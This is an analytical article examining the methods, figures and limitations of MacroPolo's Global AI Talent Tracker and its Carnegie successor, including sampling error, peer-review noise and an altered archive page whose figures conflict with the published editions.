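# MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker: its methods, their critics and their limits

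## What the tracker counted and what it reported

The Global AI Talent Tracker is a series of estimates of where leading AI researchers come from and where they work. MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, published the first edition in June 2020 and the second in 2023. Carnegie China, a center of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published a third in September 2026, after MacroPolo had closed. All three editions use researchers with papers at a single conference to represent the world's top AI researchers, and count the country where a person earned their first degree as their country of origin.

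Former US Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson founded the Paulson Institute in 2011 to work on relations between the United States and China. Matt Sheehan, a fellow at MacroPolo, and Ishan Banerjee wrote the tracker's first edition, according to its launch announcement (Paulson Institute, 2020). American politicians were then weighing visa restrictions on Chinese students, and MacroPolo thought the debate lacked evidence. *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), which presented the first findings, called good data "woefully lacking" in debates over national AI capabilities. Researchers seemed a sensible place to start because they can be counted, unlike most of what makes a country strong in AI.

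The conference is NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, a large and selective yearly meeting on machine learning. *The Global AI Talent Tracker* (2020), the first edition's landing page, reports that 15,920 researchers submitted 6,614 papers for the December 2019 meeting and that the conference accepted 21.6% of the papers.

MacroPolo (2019) had already sorted the NeurIPS 2018 papers by their authors' origin, training and workplace. *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving*, a separate MacroPolo analysis, covered a decade of the conference and estimated that about 2,800 of 15,616 authors had first degrees from China. Roughly three-quarters of those 2,800 worked outside China.

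### From 175 papers to 675 careers

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) give the fullest short account of the first edition's procedure in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a follow-up written after Sheehan moved to the Carnegie Endowment. MacroPolo drew 175 papers at random from the 1,428 that NeurIPS accepted in 2019. It then looked up all 675 authors and co-authors in public sources such as LinkedIn and personal or academic websites. It recorded each person's undergraduate university, graduate university and 2019 affiliation, along with the country of each institution.

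Because many of these researchers work for multinationals, a workplace needs two country codes, one for its location and one for the institution's headquarters. Someone at Google's Zurich laboratory, for example, works in Switzerland for an American institution. MacroPolo recorded both codes. Its chart of researchers at US institutions uses headquarters, while its chart of where China-educated researchers ended up uses location. That probably explains why, for 2019, MacroPolo put 34% of China-educated researchers in China, while Sheehan and Zhuang put 37% of them in Chinese institutions. The choice of code matters much more for Europe, where most top-tier researchers outside academia work for American companies, according to MacroPolo's *Regional Dives* for the second edition.

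MacroPolo called everyone with an accepted paper "top-tier" and equated this group with roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. It included graduate students, counting them in the place where they studied.

Yang Zhilin was one of the 675. He finished his undergraduate degree at Tsinghua University in 2015 and went to Carnegie Mellon University for a doctorate in computer science. His row therefore lists China for his first degree and the United States for both graduate school and his 2019 affiliation. The tracker counts him as a Chinese-origin researcher, as someone working in the United States, and as part of the flow from China to the United States.

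In 2023 he went back to China and founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. Each edition of the tracker draws a fresh set of papers, so his move would register only if he published at NeurIPS again and his paper was included in a later sample. If the share of researchers working in China rises between editions, some of the increase may come from people like him who returned, but it could equally come from new authors who never left.

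To find out who had actually moved, Sheehan and Zhuang had to go back to the 2019 sample, which included exactly 100 people with Chinese first degrees who were studying or working at US institutions. By 2025, 87 of them were still at US institutions, ten, including Yang Zhilin, had gone to Chinese ones, and three were at institutions elsewhere.

### The headline figures

The second edition, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), repeated the exercise on NeurIPS 2022, which had accepted 2,671 papers. The third, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), is by Damien Ma, who was at MacroPolo when the first edition came out, and Binyi Yang. It covers NeurIPS 2025 and uses AI tools to code more than 10,000 authors, a far larger sample than in earlier editions.

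| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| First degree in the US | 20% | above 13% | 13% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 41% |
| Working in the US | 59% | 42% | 34% |
| Source | Sheehan and Zhuang, from the first edition's data | MacroPolo for Chinese first degrees; Sheehan and Zhuang for workplaces; Carnegie Endowment for US first degrees | Carnegie Endowment |

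The entry for US first degrees in 2022 is a lower bound because Ma and Binyi Yang report that the share fell to 13% by 2025.

The 2022 figures also differ between publications. In December 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang gave the second edition's workplace shares as 42% for the United States and 28% for China. Nine months later, the Carnegie edition gave 46% and 27% for the same year. The US share therefore fell by 8 points between 2022 and 2025 if the first figure is used, and by 12 if the second is. China overtakes the United States either way, but anyone quoting the size of the change should take the figures for both years from the same publication.

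In 2020 the tracker showed American dominance that depended on researchers from abroad. US institutions employed nearly six times as many top-tier researchers as Chinese institutions did, and 53% of all the researchers worked outside the country where they earned their first degree. MacroPolo found that 88% of the China-educated researchers who completed graduate school in the United States had stayed to work there, while 10% had returned to China.

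MacroPolo wanted the tracker to inform the visa debate, so it then calculated the effects of revoking Chinese researchers' right to stay in America, assuming that everyone affected would return to the country of their first degree. If Washington rescinded the visas of Chinese students alone, the number of top-tier AI students in America would fall by 32% and the number in China would more than triple. If it also took away the status of every Chinese-origin researcher working in the country, America would lose 29% of its top-tier researchers, and its lead over China would shrink by two-thirds. These calculations are not forecasts, because some of those people would surely go to other countries, such as Canada or Britain.

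Researchers seemed to be moving less by the second edition. The share working abroad had fallen to 42%, and a fifth of India-educated researchers now worked in India, whereas nearly all had left in 2019. At US institutions, people with American or Chinese first degrees made up 75% of top-tier researchers, up from 58%.

In the Carnegie edition, the trend toward researchers staying in their home countries continues. Among researchers with Chinese first degrees, 69% worked in China in 2025, up from 57% in 2022. Ma and Binyi Yang attribute this to tighter US visa rules and to a booming Chinese AI industry, which makes jobs easier to find at home. The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) quotes Ma calling that industry "formidable".

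The net figures in the Carnegie edition are roughly the number of researchers working in a country minus the number who took a first degree there. They don't count people who crossed a border in 2025. The United States shows a net gain of 2,145, or about 21% of a sample of some 10,000, because 34% of the researchers work there and 13% took a first degree there. China shows a net loss of 1,729, even though it became the larger employer that year, because it educated more of these researchers than it employs.

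### How others have used it

In March 2024, Zeyi Yang (2024) recommended the second edition to readers of MIT Technology Review and interviewed its authors about the most surprising findings. When the Carnegie edition appeared in September 2026, The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reported its workplace shares to one decimal place. China's share rose from 27.1% to 40.6%, while the United States' fell from 46.4% to 34.2%.

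Policy writing also cites the tracker, sometimes inaccurately. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (January 2026) argues that a few rich countries drain talent from the rest, and cites MacroPolo for an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI research "migrates abroad". MacroPolo's 42% was the share of researchers working outside the country of their first degree, and MacroPolo reported it to show that this share had fallen by 13 percentage points in three years.

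Ma has kept to the tracker's original purpose. In November 2026 he used the new data in a Washington Post article. The article urged the US government to revoke an order from Donald Trump's first term that restricts the entry of Chinese graduate students, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026).

### The closure and the altered archive

MacroPolo shut down in 2025 after eight years. Its staff left the website up as an archive, with a notice that "no new work will be published henceforth on this site". The notice was above the staff page *Annie Inacker* in April 2025 and was still there in December.

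By April 2026 the text on the archive site had changed. Its new home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, presents "MacroPolo Archive" as an independent research platform that continues to produce analysis, but lists no operator. Another page keeps the old title, *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, and is labeled "Version 3.0". Carnegie China's edition has the same name and version number but opposite findings.

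On the altered page, only 11% of China-educated researchers work in China, down from 16% in 2019, and 72% work in the United States. The Carnegie edition has 57% working in China in 2022 and 69% in 2025. The altered page lists two more conferences, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which could shift the share somewhat, but not from 69% to 11%. Nor could they explain why the page gives 16% for 2019 under MacroPolo's name, when MacroPolo itself had published 34% for that year.

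Multiplying the share of researchers with Chinese first degrees by the share of those graduates who work in China tests which set of figures is consistent. The product should be close to the share of all researchers working in China, provided that few people move there from elsewhere. For 2019, 29% times 34% is about 10%, and MacroPolo counted 10.6%. For 2022 the product is about 27%, against a published 27% or 28%, and for 2025 it is 39%, against 41%. If the altered page's 16% replaces the 34%, the 2019 product falls below 5%, which would mean that more than half of the researchers working in China that year had taken their first degrees abroad.

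The sample size is also inconsistent with the stated method, which is to count every author on the accepted papers at the three conferences. The page lists 9,087 such papers but only 4,622 unique researchers, or about one for every two papers. NeurIPS 2025 alone had 25,677 authors on 5,823 papers, more than four per paper. Elsewhere the same page attributes the 4,622 to NeurIPS 2024 only, which is still barely more than one author per paper. The share of researchers trained in China is 38% on the tracker page and 47% on the home page. The site's *Methodology* page is a few general sentences long and doesn't mention the 175 papers or the 675 authors.

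At least one paper appears to have relied on the altered site. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI policies of seven countries and the European Union. In an appendix table on talent, its entry for China attributes to MacroPolo the finding that 11% of China-educated elite researchers worked in China, compared with 16% in 2019. It cites a "Global AI Talent Tracker 3.0" from "MacroPolo Archive, Paulson Institute", with data from NeurIPS 2024, ICML 2024 and ICLR 2025. MacroPolo never published a third edition, and the percentages, conferences and years all match the altered page. The 11% almost certainly came from the altered site, but the paper credits it to an institute that had already closed the project.

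This does little damage here because Prabhakar and colleagues use the table only as background and exclude it from their policy scores. But a reader who saw the 11% there would conclude that China was keeping a small and shrinking share of its own graduates, when both MacroPolo's editions and the Carnegie edition indicate the opposite.

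## How the sample was drawn and how exact the figures are

MacroPolo reported the 2019 figures in *America's Got AI Talent* without margins of error. If it had picked its 675 people individually at random from a list of all the authors, the 29% share with a Chinese first degree would have a margin of about ±3.4 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.29 × 0.71 / 675)). A range calculated this way would include the true share 19 times in 20.

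MacroPolo drew 175 papers and included everyone on them, which statisticians call a cluster sample. Co-authors often share a laboratory, and people in the same laboratory often come from the same country. If a paper's first author studied at Tsinghua, the other people on it therefore add less information than unrelated people would. If everyone on a paper always came from the same country, the 675 authors would provide no more information than 175 people drawn individually.

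The standard correction multiplies the variance, which is proportional to the square of the margin of error, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The average number of authors per paper is m, which is 675/175 = 3.86, and ρ measures how similar co-authors are, from 0 if they are no more alike than strangers to 1 if they are always the same.

| ρ | Variance multiplied by | Margin on the 29% | Equivalent number of unrelated authors |
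|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | ±3.4 points | 675 |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | ±4.7 points | 363 |
| 0.5 | 2.43 | ±5.3 points | 278 |
| 1 | 3.86 | ±6.7 points | 175 |

These values of ρ are illustrative, and the real one would have to be calculated from MacroPolo's raw data. It is probably higher for workplaces than for first degrees, since co-authors often work in the same building. The formula also ignores two smaller effects. Papers differ in their number of authors, which widens the margin, and the 175 sampled papers were 12% of the conference's total, which narrows it.

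The rise from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022 still holds after allowing for these uncertainties. The second edition's main page gives the number of papers NeurIPS accepted but not the number of authors MacroPolo sampled, so its margin is uncertain. Voxel51's *NeurIPS 2023 and the State of AI Research* gives an average of 4.66 authors per paper in 2022. Using that average and a ρ of 0.5, a second sample as large as the first would put a margin of about ±8 points on the 18-point rise. With a sample of only 100 authors, the margin would be ±17 points, still smaller than the rise.

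### Claims about small groups

The second edition's claim that one-fifth of India-educated researchers had stayed in India is much less reliable. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, India-educated researchers made up 11% of those at US institutions in the first edition, or about 44 people. Including those who worked elsewhere, there were perhaps 50. If the second edition found about as many, one-fifth would be ten people, and the true share could be anywhere from 9% to 31%, even before allowing for clustering. Clustering could be severe, because two or three papers from a single Indian laboratory might supply all ten. India may well have kept more of its researchers, but "one-fifth" is far too exact a figure.

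MacroPolo warned in its *Regional Dives* that the samples "can be quite small" and that the one for the Middle East, which covered eight countries, had fewer than 35 people. On the same page, it still concluded that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had become more attractive places to work. With a sample this small, one new paper from one university could produce that result.

The page also lists Japan as having lost 85% of its top-tier talent since 2019 and Singapore 65%. MacroPolo didn't follow the same people between editions, so the percentages must describe either graduates working abroad or a drop between two samples. If each country had 20 people in the sample, and Japan had lost 17 and Singapore 13, the plausible range would be 64% to 95% for Japan and 43% to 82% for Singapore. These ranges overlap too much to tell which country did worse.

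South Korea shows how such a figure can mislead when compared with a later one. In *Inside the China-US Competition for AI Experts*, an Odd Lots podcast interview, Damien Ma said that the country had retained 90% of its talent. The Carnegie Endowment put South Korea's retention at 77% in 2025, the second-highest rate in its study. The apparent fall may not be real, because if the 90% meant 27 people out of 30, the true rate in 2022 could have been as low as 74%.

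MacroPolo's weakest samples came from studies that predate the tracker, though those studies did publish their margins of error. *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) identified 1,087 people with Chinese surnames among the 3,824 who wrote non-elite papers at NeurIPS 2018, then looked up a random sample of 69. It estimated that 955 of the 1,087, or 88%, were Chinese-born, about a quarter of all 3,824 authors. Sampling people instead of papers avoids the clustering problem, and starting from surnames saves a lot of searching. The published margin of ±7.8 points is right for the 88% estimate but too narrow for the study's other findings. For example, the margin for the 59% of Chinese-born researchers at US institutions is about ±12 points, because only about 60 of the 69 people sampled were Chinese-born.

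One figure in that study rested on 14 Chinese-born people who had attended graduate school in the United States and had since changed employers. Eleven worked for US institutions and three for Chinese ones, which gave a stay rate of 78%, ±22 points. MacroPolo warned that it had less confidence in this estimate. A year later the first edition put the stay rate at 88%, which is within that margin, so the difference is not evidence that behavior changed.

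In its analysis of ten years of NeurIPS authors, also from 2019, MacroPolo gave wider margins of error for narrower groups. The margins were ±10% for the number of China-educated researchers, ±19% for those outside China and ±23% for those in the United States. MacroPolo estimated the last group at about 1,700 people, so the true number could have been between 1,300 and 2,100.

### Authors without a traceable degree

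Margins of error cover only the chance variation from sampling, not any bias from missing data on people whose careers the researchers couldn't reconstruct. A larger sample doesn't reduce that bias.

Suppose half of all authors have first degrees from Chinese universities, and a search finds the degrees of 80% of this group but 95% of the rest. Chinese degrees will then make up 46% of those found instead of 50%, however large the sample is. If the search finds both groups' degrees equally often, the missing records don't bias the shares.

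In *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts*, MacroPolo left out some authors with Chinese surnames at Chinese institutions because it could not find where they had taken their first degrees. It suggested that this might partly offset another error, that Chinese-born people who had studied in America could count as American. That seems wrong, because both errors lower the Chinese count and so would add up.

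The first edition appears to have had gaps too. The 100 people whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed up were 56% of the China-educated researchers, so there were about 179 in all. If they made up 29% of the total, the total is about 615, not 675. Allowing for rounding, between 43 and 75 authors are missing, most likely because MacroPolo couldn't find their first degrees and left them out of the shares. The true China-educated share of the sample was between about 27%, if none of the missing authors had studied in China, and about 35%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is about as wide as the one from sampling error.

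The direction of the bias depends on where the records come from. *One Venue, Two Conferences* (2022), a study of how Chinese and American NeurIPS authors cite each other, took its author data from AMiner, a Chinese company. Its researchers had to discard 43% of the papers for lack of author information, and they expected the remainder to contain too many Chinese papers. MacroPolo relied on LinkedIn and personal websites, which could plausibly have had the opposite effect.

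### Fractional counts in the rankings of institutions

The tracker counts people for its country shares, but it ranks institutions by what MacroPolo called a "fractional count of authors". Each paper has a total weight of one, split equally among its authors and credited to their institutions. If a paper has four authors, three at Tsinghua and one at Google, then Tsinghua gets 0.75 and Google 0.25. This is meant to keep papers with very long author lists from dominating the ranking. A laboratory that puts 20 people on one paper scores 1, while a laboratory with five two-author papers scores 5, although at most 10 people wrote them.

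*Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) instead split each paper equally among the institutions named on it, regardless of how many authors each had, so Tsinghua and Google would get half each. It recorded affiliations it could not match to a country as unknown and left them out of the shares.

So institutions are not ranked by headcount, and small samples make their ranks vary by chance. An institution with 1% of the authors in a sample of 675 has about seven people, perhaps from two papers. The Carnegie Endowment reported that KAIST, a South Korean university, had climbed twelve places since 2022 to third. Part of that climb could be noise in the 2022 ranking.

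### Two studies of NeurIPS 2025

In March 2026 The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to 600 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS 2025. Six months later the Carnegie edition covered 10,280 authors from the same conference, a figure 凤凰网 took from Ma's Washington Post article. Comparing the two is the best available check on the method, because two teams studied the same population separately.

| NeurIPS 2025 | The Economist | Carnegie Endowment |
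|---|---|---|
| Authors covered | almost 4,000 | 10,280 of 25,677 |
| First degree in China | 51% | 57% |
| First degree in the US | 12% | 13% |
| Working in China | 37% | 41% |
| Working in the US | 32% | 34% |
| China-educated researchers who work in China | 68% | 69% |

The first gap, of six points, is too large for chance to explain. The Economist's papers averaged between six and seven authors each, so clustering matters more than it did in 2019. The margin of error on The Economist's 51% is about ±3 points at ρ = 0.5 and ±4 even at ρ = 1. The four-point gap in the share working in China is borderline, and the two-point gap for the United States is well within the margin.

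Both studies found that just over two-thirds of China-educated researchers work in China (last row of the table). They differ on how many researchers were educated in China, and this mostly explains why they also differ on how many work there.

The way the Carnegie edition chose authors may have skewed its figures. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) describes how Ma and Binyi Yang assembled their data. They used the career histories that researchers enter on OpenReview, the platform where authors submit NeurIPS papers, and traced those with a full record from first degree to current employer. They used AI tools, and people checked the output. The resulting sample of 10,280 is very large but not random, because it leaves out the 60% of authors who weren't traced.

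The two studies would agree if 47% of the authors left out had Chinese first degrees, against 57% of those included. A small selection bias could produce that difference. The Economist cites figures from Digital Science, a data firm, showing that 47% of China's active AI researchers are students, compared with about 30% in the West. If students list their bachelor's degrees more often than professors do, requiring a full history will overstate China's share.

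The gap could also arise if The Economist included authors with no known first degree in its total. If they made up a tenth of the sample, leaving them out would raise its 51% to 57%. The two teams may also have weighted prolific authors differently. A random draw of papers is more likely to pick up someone with five papers than someone with one, whereas a list of authors includes each person once.

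Workplace coding is a less likely explanation. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, examined every accepted paper at NeurIPS 2025 and noted a growing number of authors with two affiliations, often a university and a company. Researchers who code workplaces have to choose one. In their follow-up of the 2019 sample, Sheehan and Zhuang used the affiliation on a person's new research and, where there were two, checked personal websites for the main one. Another team could easily choose differently. Coding by headquarters instead of location also affects the figures, but it mostly moves people from other countries' totals to the American total, so it can't explain why Carnegie's figures are higher for both China and the United States. Workplace coding also has no effect on the figures for where people took their first degrees.

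The Economist also counted lead authors, and found 2,152 based in China and 1,810 in the United States. Its country totals add up to 5,763, nearly one for each of the 5,823 accepted papers, so this count has almost no sampling error. China's share is 37% and America's is 31%, very close to the results from the 600 papers. This gives some reason to prefer the lower figure for China to the Carnegie edition's 41%, but doesn't prove the 41% wrong, because lead authors are not a cross-section of all authors. Only 28 of the lead authors were in India. At that rate a sample of 675 people would include about three, so a sample of a few hundred provides little evidence about countries with few authors.

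### The 2022 baseline and the growth of the conference

Comparisons over time are also a problem because published figures for 2022 differ. The Carnegie Endowment puts the US workplace share for that year four points above MacroPolo's 42%, and China's one point below MacroPolo's 28%.

If both figures come from the same sample, sampling chance can't explain the difference. Someone must have changed a definition, corrected records or dropped some people. Removing authors with incomplete records would tend to raise both countries' shares, but China's fell. A switch from classifying researchers by location to classifying them by their employer's headquarters would fit better, since it would add Google's researchers in London and Zurich to the American total and take Microsoft's researchers in Beijing out of the Chinese one, but this is only an inference from the pattern. Until the cause is known,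 the four extra points of American decline since 2022 in the Carnegie series are best left out of any argument.

The shares also don't show how much the conference has grown. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,823 in 2025. At 3.86 authors a paper, the 2019 conference had at most about 5,500 authors, of whom 59%, or roughly 3,250, worked at US institutions. In 2025, 34% of 25,677 authors did, or about 8,700. The US share fell by 25 points, but the number of researchers at US institutions grew to more than two and a half times its 2019 level. The number working in China grew much faster, from about 600 to more than 10,000.

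The number of authors working in the United States also rose after 2022, whichever baseline is used. The 2022 conference had 2,671 papers with an average of 4.66 authors each, so it had at most about 12,400 authors, of whom between 5,200 and 5,700 worked in the United States.

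## Whether a NeurIPS paper identifies top researchers, and whom it misses

MacroPolo gets its "top 20%" by applying the acceptance rate for papers, 21.6% in 2019, to people. But the physicist Stephen Hsu (2021), in *Global AI Talent Flows*, put the number of accepted authors at about 5,000, which is 31% of the 15,920 people who submitted. The upper estimate of 5,500 authors would make the share 35%.

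The share of researchers who get a paper accepted is higher than the share of papers accepted, because many researchers submit more than one. At a 21.6% acceptance rate, someone with three submissions has a 52% chance of getting at least one accepted, if the decisions are independent. According to figures that NeurIPS (2019) published after the reviewing, 85 people each submitted ten or more papers, with an average acceptance rate of 24.7%, slightly above the overall rate. At that rate, and on the same assumption, an author with ten submissions has a 94% chance of getting at least one accepted and so counting as top-tier.

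Even the 31% covers only people who submitted papers, and most people who work in AI never do. *Technical Tiers* (2025), a study by the European think tank Interface, identified about 1.6 million technical AI workers in 2024. The 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025 would be 1.6% of them, but it would be just as wrong to call them the top 1.6%, because the other workers weren't competing for a place at the conference.

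The label also doesn't reflect how much each author contributed, so a student who ran one experiment counts as much as the professor who conceived the project. MacroPolo kept "top ~20%" for the second edition, although the acceptance rate had risen to 25.6%. The safest reading of "top-tier" is "had a paper accepted at NeurIPS that year".

### Who counts as "most elite"

MacroPolo also singled out a smaller group within the top tier, but it kept changing how it described that group. *The Talent*, an early MacroPolo page on Chinese researchers, treated researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation as the top 1%, because the conference chose about 1% of submissions for these talks. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* used the same label for the 113 researchers with oral papers at NeurIPS 2018. Ten of them were Chinese-born, and all ten worked at a US institution or were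 about to join one.

In the first edition, "most elite" meant the top 0.5%, according to China Banking News, which again fits researchers with oral papers. Synced's *NeurIPS 2019 the Numbers* (2019) lists 36 orals, about 0.5% of submissions. Those papers would have had about 140 authors, so the 10% with Chinese first degrees were only about 14 people.

The second edition uses "top ~2%" instead, including for 2019, but its 2019 figures are the same ones the first edition gave for the top 0.5%. *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* (2025), an article from the Washington think tank ITIF, reproduces them: 35% had US first degrees, 10% had Chinese ones, and 65% worked in the United States. The 2% label also doesn't match any obvious group from 2019, because adding that year's 164 spotlights (five-minute talks) to the orals gives 3% of submissions.

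ITIF reports that China's share of the most elite researchers rose from 10% in 2019 to 26% in 2022, but the comparison is unsound if the 2019 group was the top 0.5% and the 2022 group the top 2%. If MacroPolo had used a 2% group in 2019 as well, the original group would have made up a quarter of it. If the other three-quarters had resembled the top tier as a whole, which was 29% Chinese by first degree, China's share would already have been 24%. They probably resembled the original group more than that, so widening the group would have raised China's share by less. Still, the 16-point rise is not safe to quote without knowing how MacroPolo chose each group.

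The Carnegie Endowment calls every accepted author "elite", so its 57% for China in 2025 is comparable with the second edition's 47% for the top tier, not with that edition's 26% for the elite tier.

### When two committees judge the same paper

NeurIPS has twice measured how much luck affects which papers it accepts. In 2014 the program chairs gave about 10% of submissions to two committees, which reviewed them separately. The 2021 chairs repeated this on a larger scale, without telling the committees that the papers had been duplicated. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the results.

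| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if decisions were random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. They disagreed on only 23% of all papers, but both rejected most papers, so they would have agreed on many even by chance. An author whose only submission was accepted would therefore have had a roughly even chance of missing the top tier if different people had reviewed it.

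Many of these papers were borderline, and the disagreement falls to 16% if near misses count as agreement. The 2021 experiment may also have exaggerated the inconsistency, because some authors replied only to the reviewers who gave them better scores.

The committees agreed least about the best papers. In 2021 one set of committees chose 29 papers for orals or spotlights and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists, which is just 8% better than chance. Six papers received an oral from one committee, but the other committee accepted all six only as posters. So MacroPolo's most elite researchers probably wrote papers that deserved a place at the conference, but chance had a lot to do with which of those papers became orals.

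In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), the chairs who had run the first experiment, used their saved review scores to revisit the 2014 papers seven years later. After correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half the variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers didn't share. Among 414 accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation with later citations (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones, and that the field should rely less on top conferences when judging individuals.

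This weakens MacroPolo's reason for studying these researchers, which was that they were the most likely to lead breakthroughs. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports a talk in which the economist Susan Athey said that short-term measures are useful when they predict long-term outcomes well. A NeurIPS paper is some evidence that a researcher does competent work, but much weaker evidence that the researcher will make a breakthrough.

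National shares are more reliable than individual labels because random errors largely cancel out. Suppose two countries each submit 1,000 equally good papers, and each paper has a 25% chance of acceptance. Each country will have about 250 papers accepted, give or take 27, or close to half of the total. But if reviewers accept 30% of one country's papers and 20% of the other's, the split becomes 60 to 40, and a larger conference won't correct it.

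Noise in reviewing systematically pulls each country's share of accepted papers toward its share of submissions. If a country submits half the papers but writes 70% of the best ones, perfect reviewers would give it 70% of the places and a lottery would give it 50%. Its actual share would fall somewhere in between. A country can therefore raise its share by submitting more papers, even if its best work hasn't improved.

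There are also hints of bias in the 2019 data. NeurIPS reported an acceptance rate of about one in ten for papers by teams with no member invited to review or oversee reviewing, compared with about 35% for papers by senior area chairs, who supervise the reviewing. Papers that had been posted online and seen by a reviewer were accepted 34% of the time, compared with 17% for papers that hadn't been posted. The conference chairs pointed out that the posted papers may have been better, or that reviewers may have favored well-known names. If reputation did help, it probably benefited American institutions most, since they employed most of the accepted authors that year.

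### Researchers who publish little or elsewhere

A larger bias may come from who submits papers. The Economist gave two reasons why the conference might overstate China's strength. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion. China's culture of open-source models may also encourage its researchers to publish, while leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive labs.

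The Economist looked up 483 people credited as contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. Roughly 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree. This gap may be exaggerated because the GPT-5 list includes marketing, design and leadership staff, while almost everyone on a NeurIPS paper does research. But the different definitions of a Chinese education may understate the gap, since counting only first degrees could lower the 15% but not raise it.

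For non-researchers to explain the gap, they would have to make up about 57% of the list. Fifteen percent of 483 is about 72 people, and if they were all researchers and made up 35% of the researchers on the list, there would be only about 207 researchers. That seems too few, so OpenAI probably does have a smaller proportion of Chinese-trained researchers than American institutions at NeurIPS do.

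Other closed labs may differ. According to a leaked list, also cited by The Economist, half of the researchers at Meta's "superintelligence lab" were from China. Including closed labs could therefore raise or lower China's share of first degrees, but it would almost certainly raise the share of researchers who work in the United States.

Some lab researchers appear in the data, including authors with joint university and company posts. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Google ranked first among institutions in 2022 and Peking University ranked first in 2025. Google could have lost the lead because it published less or because Chinese universities published more, and the change in ranking doesn't show which happened.

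In January 2021, Hsu had the opposite worry, that a count of conference papers probably missed a lot of world-class work at Chinese technology companies, especially on running AI systems at scale. Tsinghua and Peking University were the only Chinese institutions in MacroPolo's top 25, and he doubted that they had more top talent than the large companies.

DeepSeek's success four years later gave his argument some support. The Chinese company's R1 model surprised its rivals in January 2025, and The Economist found that none of its core contributors had a degree from outside China. The tracker would count such people only if they had papers at NeurIPS. But one team is little evidence of how many other engineers at Chinese companies the tracker misses.

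### Other ways of counting

Using more conferences would reduce the dependence on NeurIPS. Element AI, a Canadian company, surveyed authors at 21 conferences for a 2019 report, which appears to be the source of the figures in BestHub's *Where Are the World's AI Experts?* The survey put 46% of researchers in the United States and just over 11% in China, compared with 59% and 11% in MacroPolo's figures for NeurIPS 2019. Both surveys missed people who don't publish, and 77% of the authors in Element AI's survey worked in academia.

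Ranking researchers by citations produces a different group again. *Voices of Innovation*, a study by Georgetown University's CSET, found that the most-cited AI researchers in the United States were more likely to work for companies than those with the most publications. CSET combined three top-100 lists, based on publications, citations and the h-index, a measure that combines the two. Identical lists would have yielded 100 people and lists with no overlap 300. The total was 217, so even these closely related measures often identify different people.

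Most of the 217 were late in their careers or retired, so the list is a poor guide to a debate about student visas. NeurIPS is much better suited to that debate because it includes many graduate students.

Workforce data include people who never publish. Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) uses online professional profiles and job postings collected by the data firm Revelio Labs. In its data, the United States and India have the most AI workers, and the United States leads among AI researchers and engineers, the most specialized category. India has over 16% of the AI workforce in these data but supplied only 0.5% of the lead authors The Economist counted at NeurIPS 2025. NeurIPS is therefore a poor guide to where companies can hire people to build and run AI products.

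These workforce data can't show whether China has overtaken the United States, because they leave out China's domestic workforce. Sorting workers by skill is also difficult. For its 2025 study, Interface used a language model to sort workers into three categories, and the model matched human judgments on 80 of 100 test profiles. Suppose it missed a fifth of the true specialists and wrongly labeled a fifth of everyone else as specialists. A country where 10% of AI workers were specialists would then appear to have 26%, close to the 27% that Interface reported for South Korea, the highest of any country. The real errors may distort the figures less, but workforce data, like conference papers, measure talent only indirectly.

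### The case for staying with NeurIPS

In 2019, before it launched the tracker, MacroPolo called a single conference "necessarily incomplete" and said that citation counts, other conferences and machine learning contests were needed too. It intended to add such measures in later work, but both editions of the tracker used NeurIPS alone. In the second edition, MacroPolo said it did this to compare "apples to apples".

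The Carnegie Endowment makes the same defense, adding that its edition extends the only continuous study of elite AI talent over the past six years. That continuity is a good reason not to switch conferences mid-series. If Chinese promotion rules inflated China's share equally in every edition, they would distort the size of that share but couldn't explain its growth. But comparisons over time become unreliable when publishing habits change, as they have with American researchers moving to secretive labs.

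How much these omissions matter depends on the claim. In the Carnegie edition, the share of researchers working in China in 2025 was seven percentage points higher than the share working in the United States, or about 1,800 people if the gap holds across all the conference's authors. If American labs employed 1,800 more researchers of similar ability who had no paper at the conference, the two countries would be level. Closing The Economist's five-point gap would take only about 1,300. Several large labs could plausibly have that many between them, although similar researchers at Chinese companies would offset some of them.

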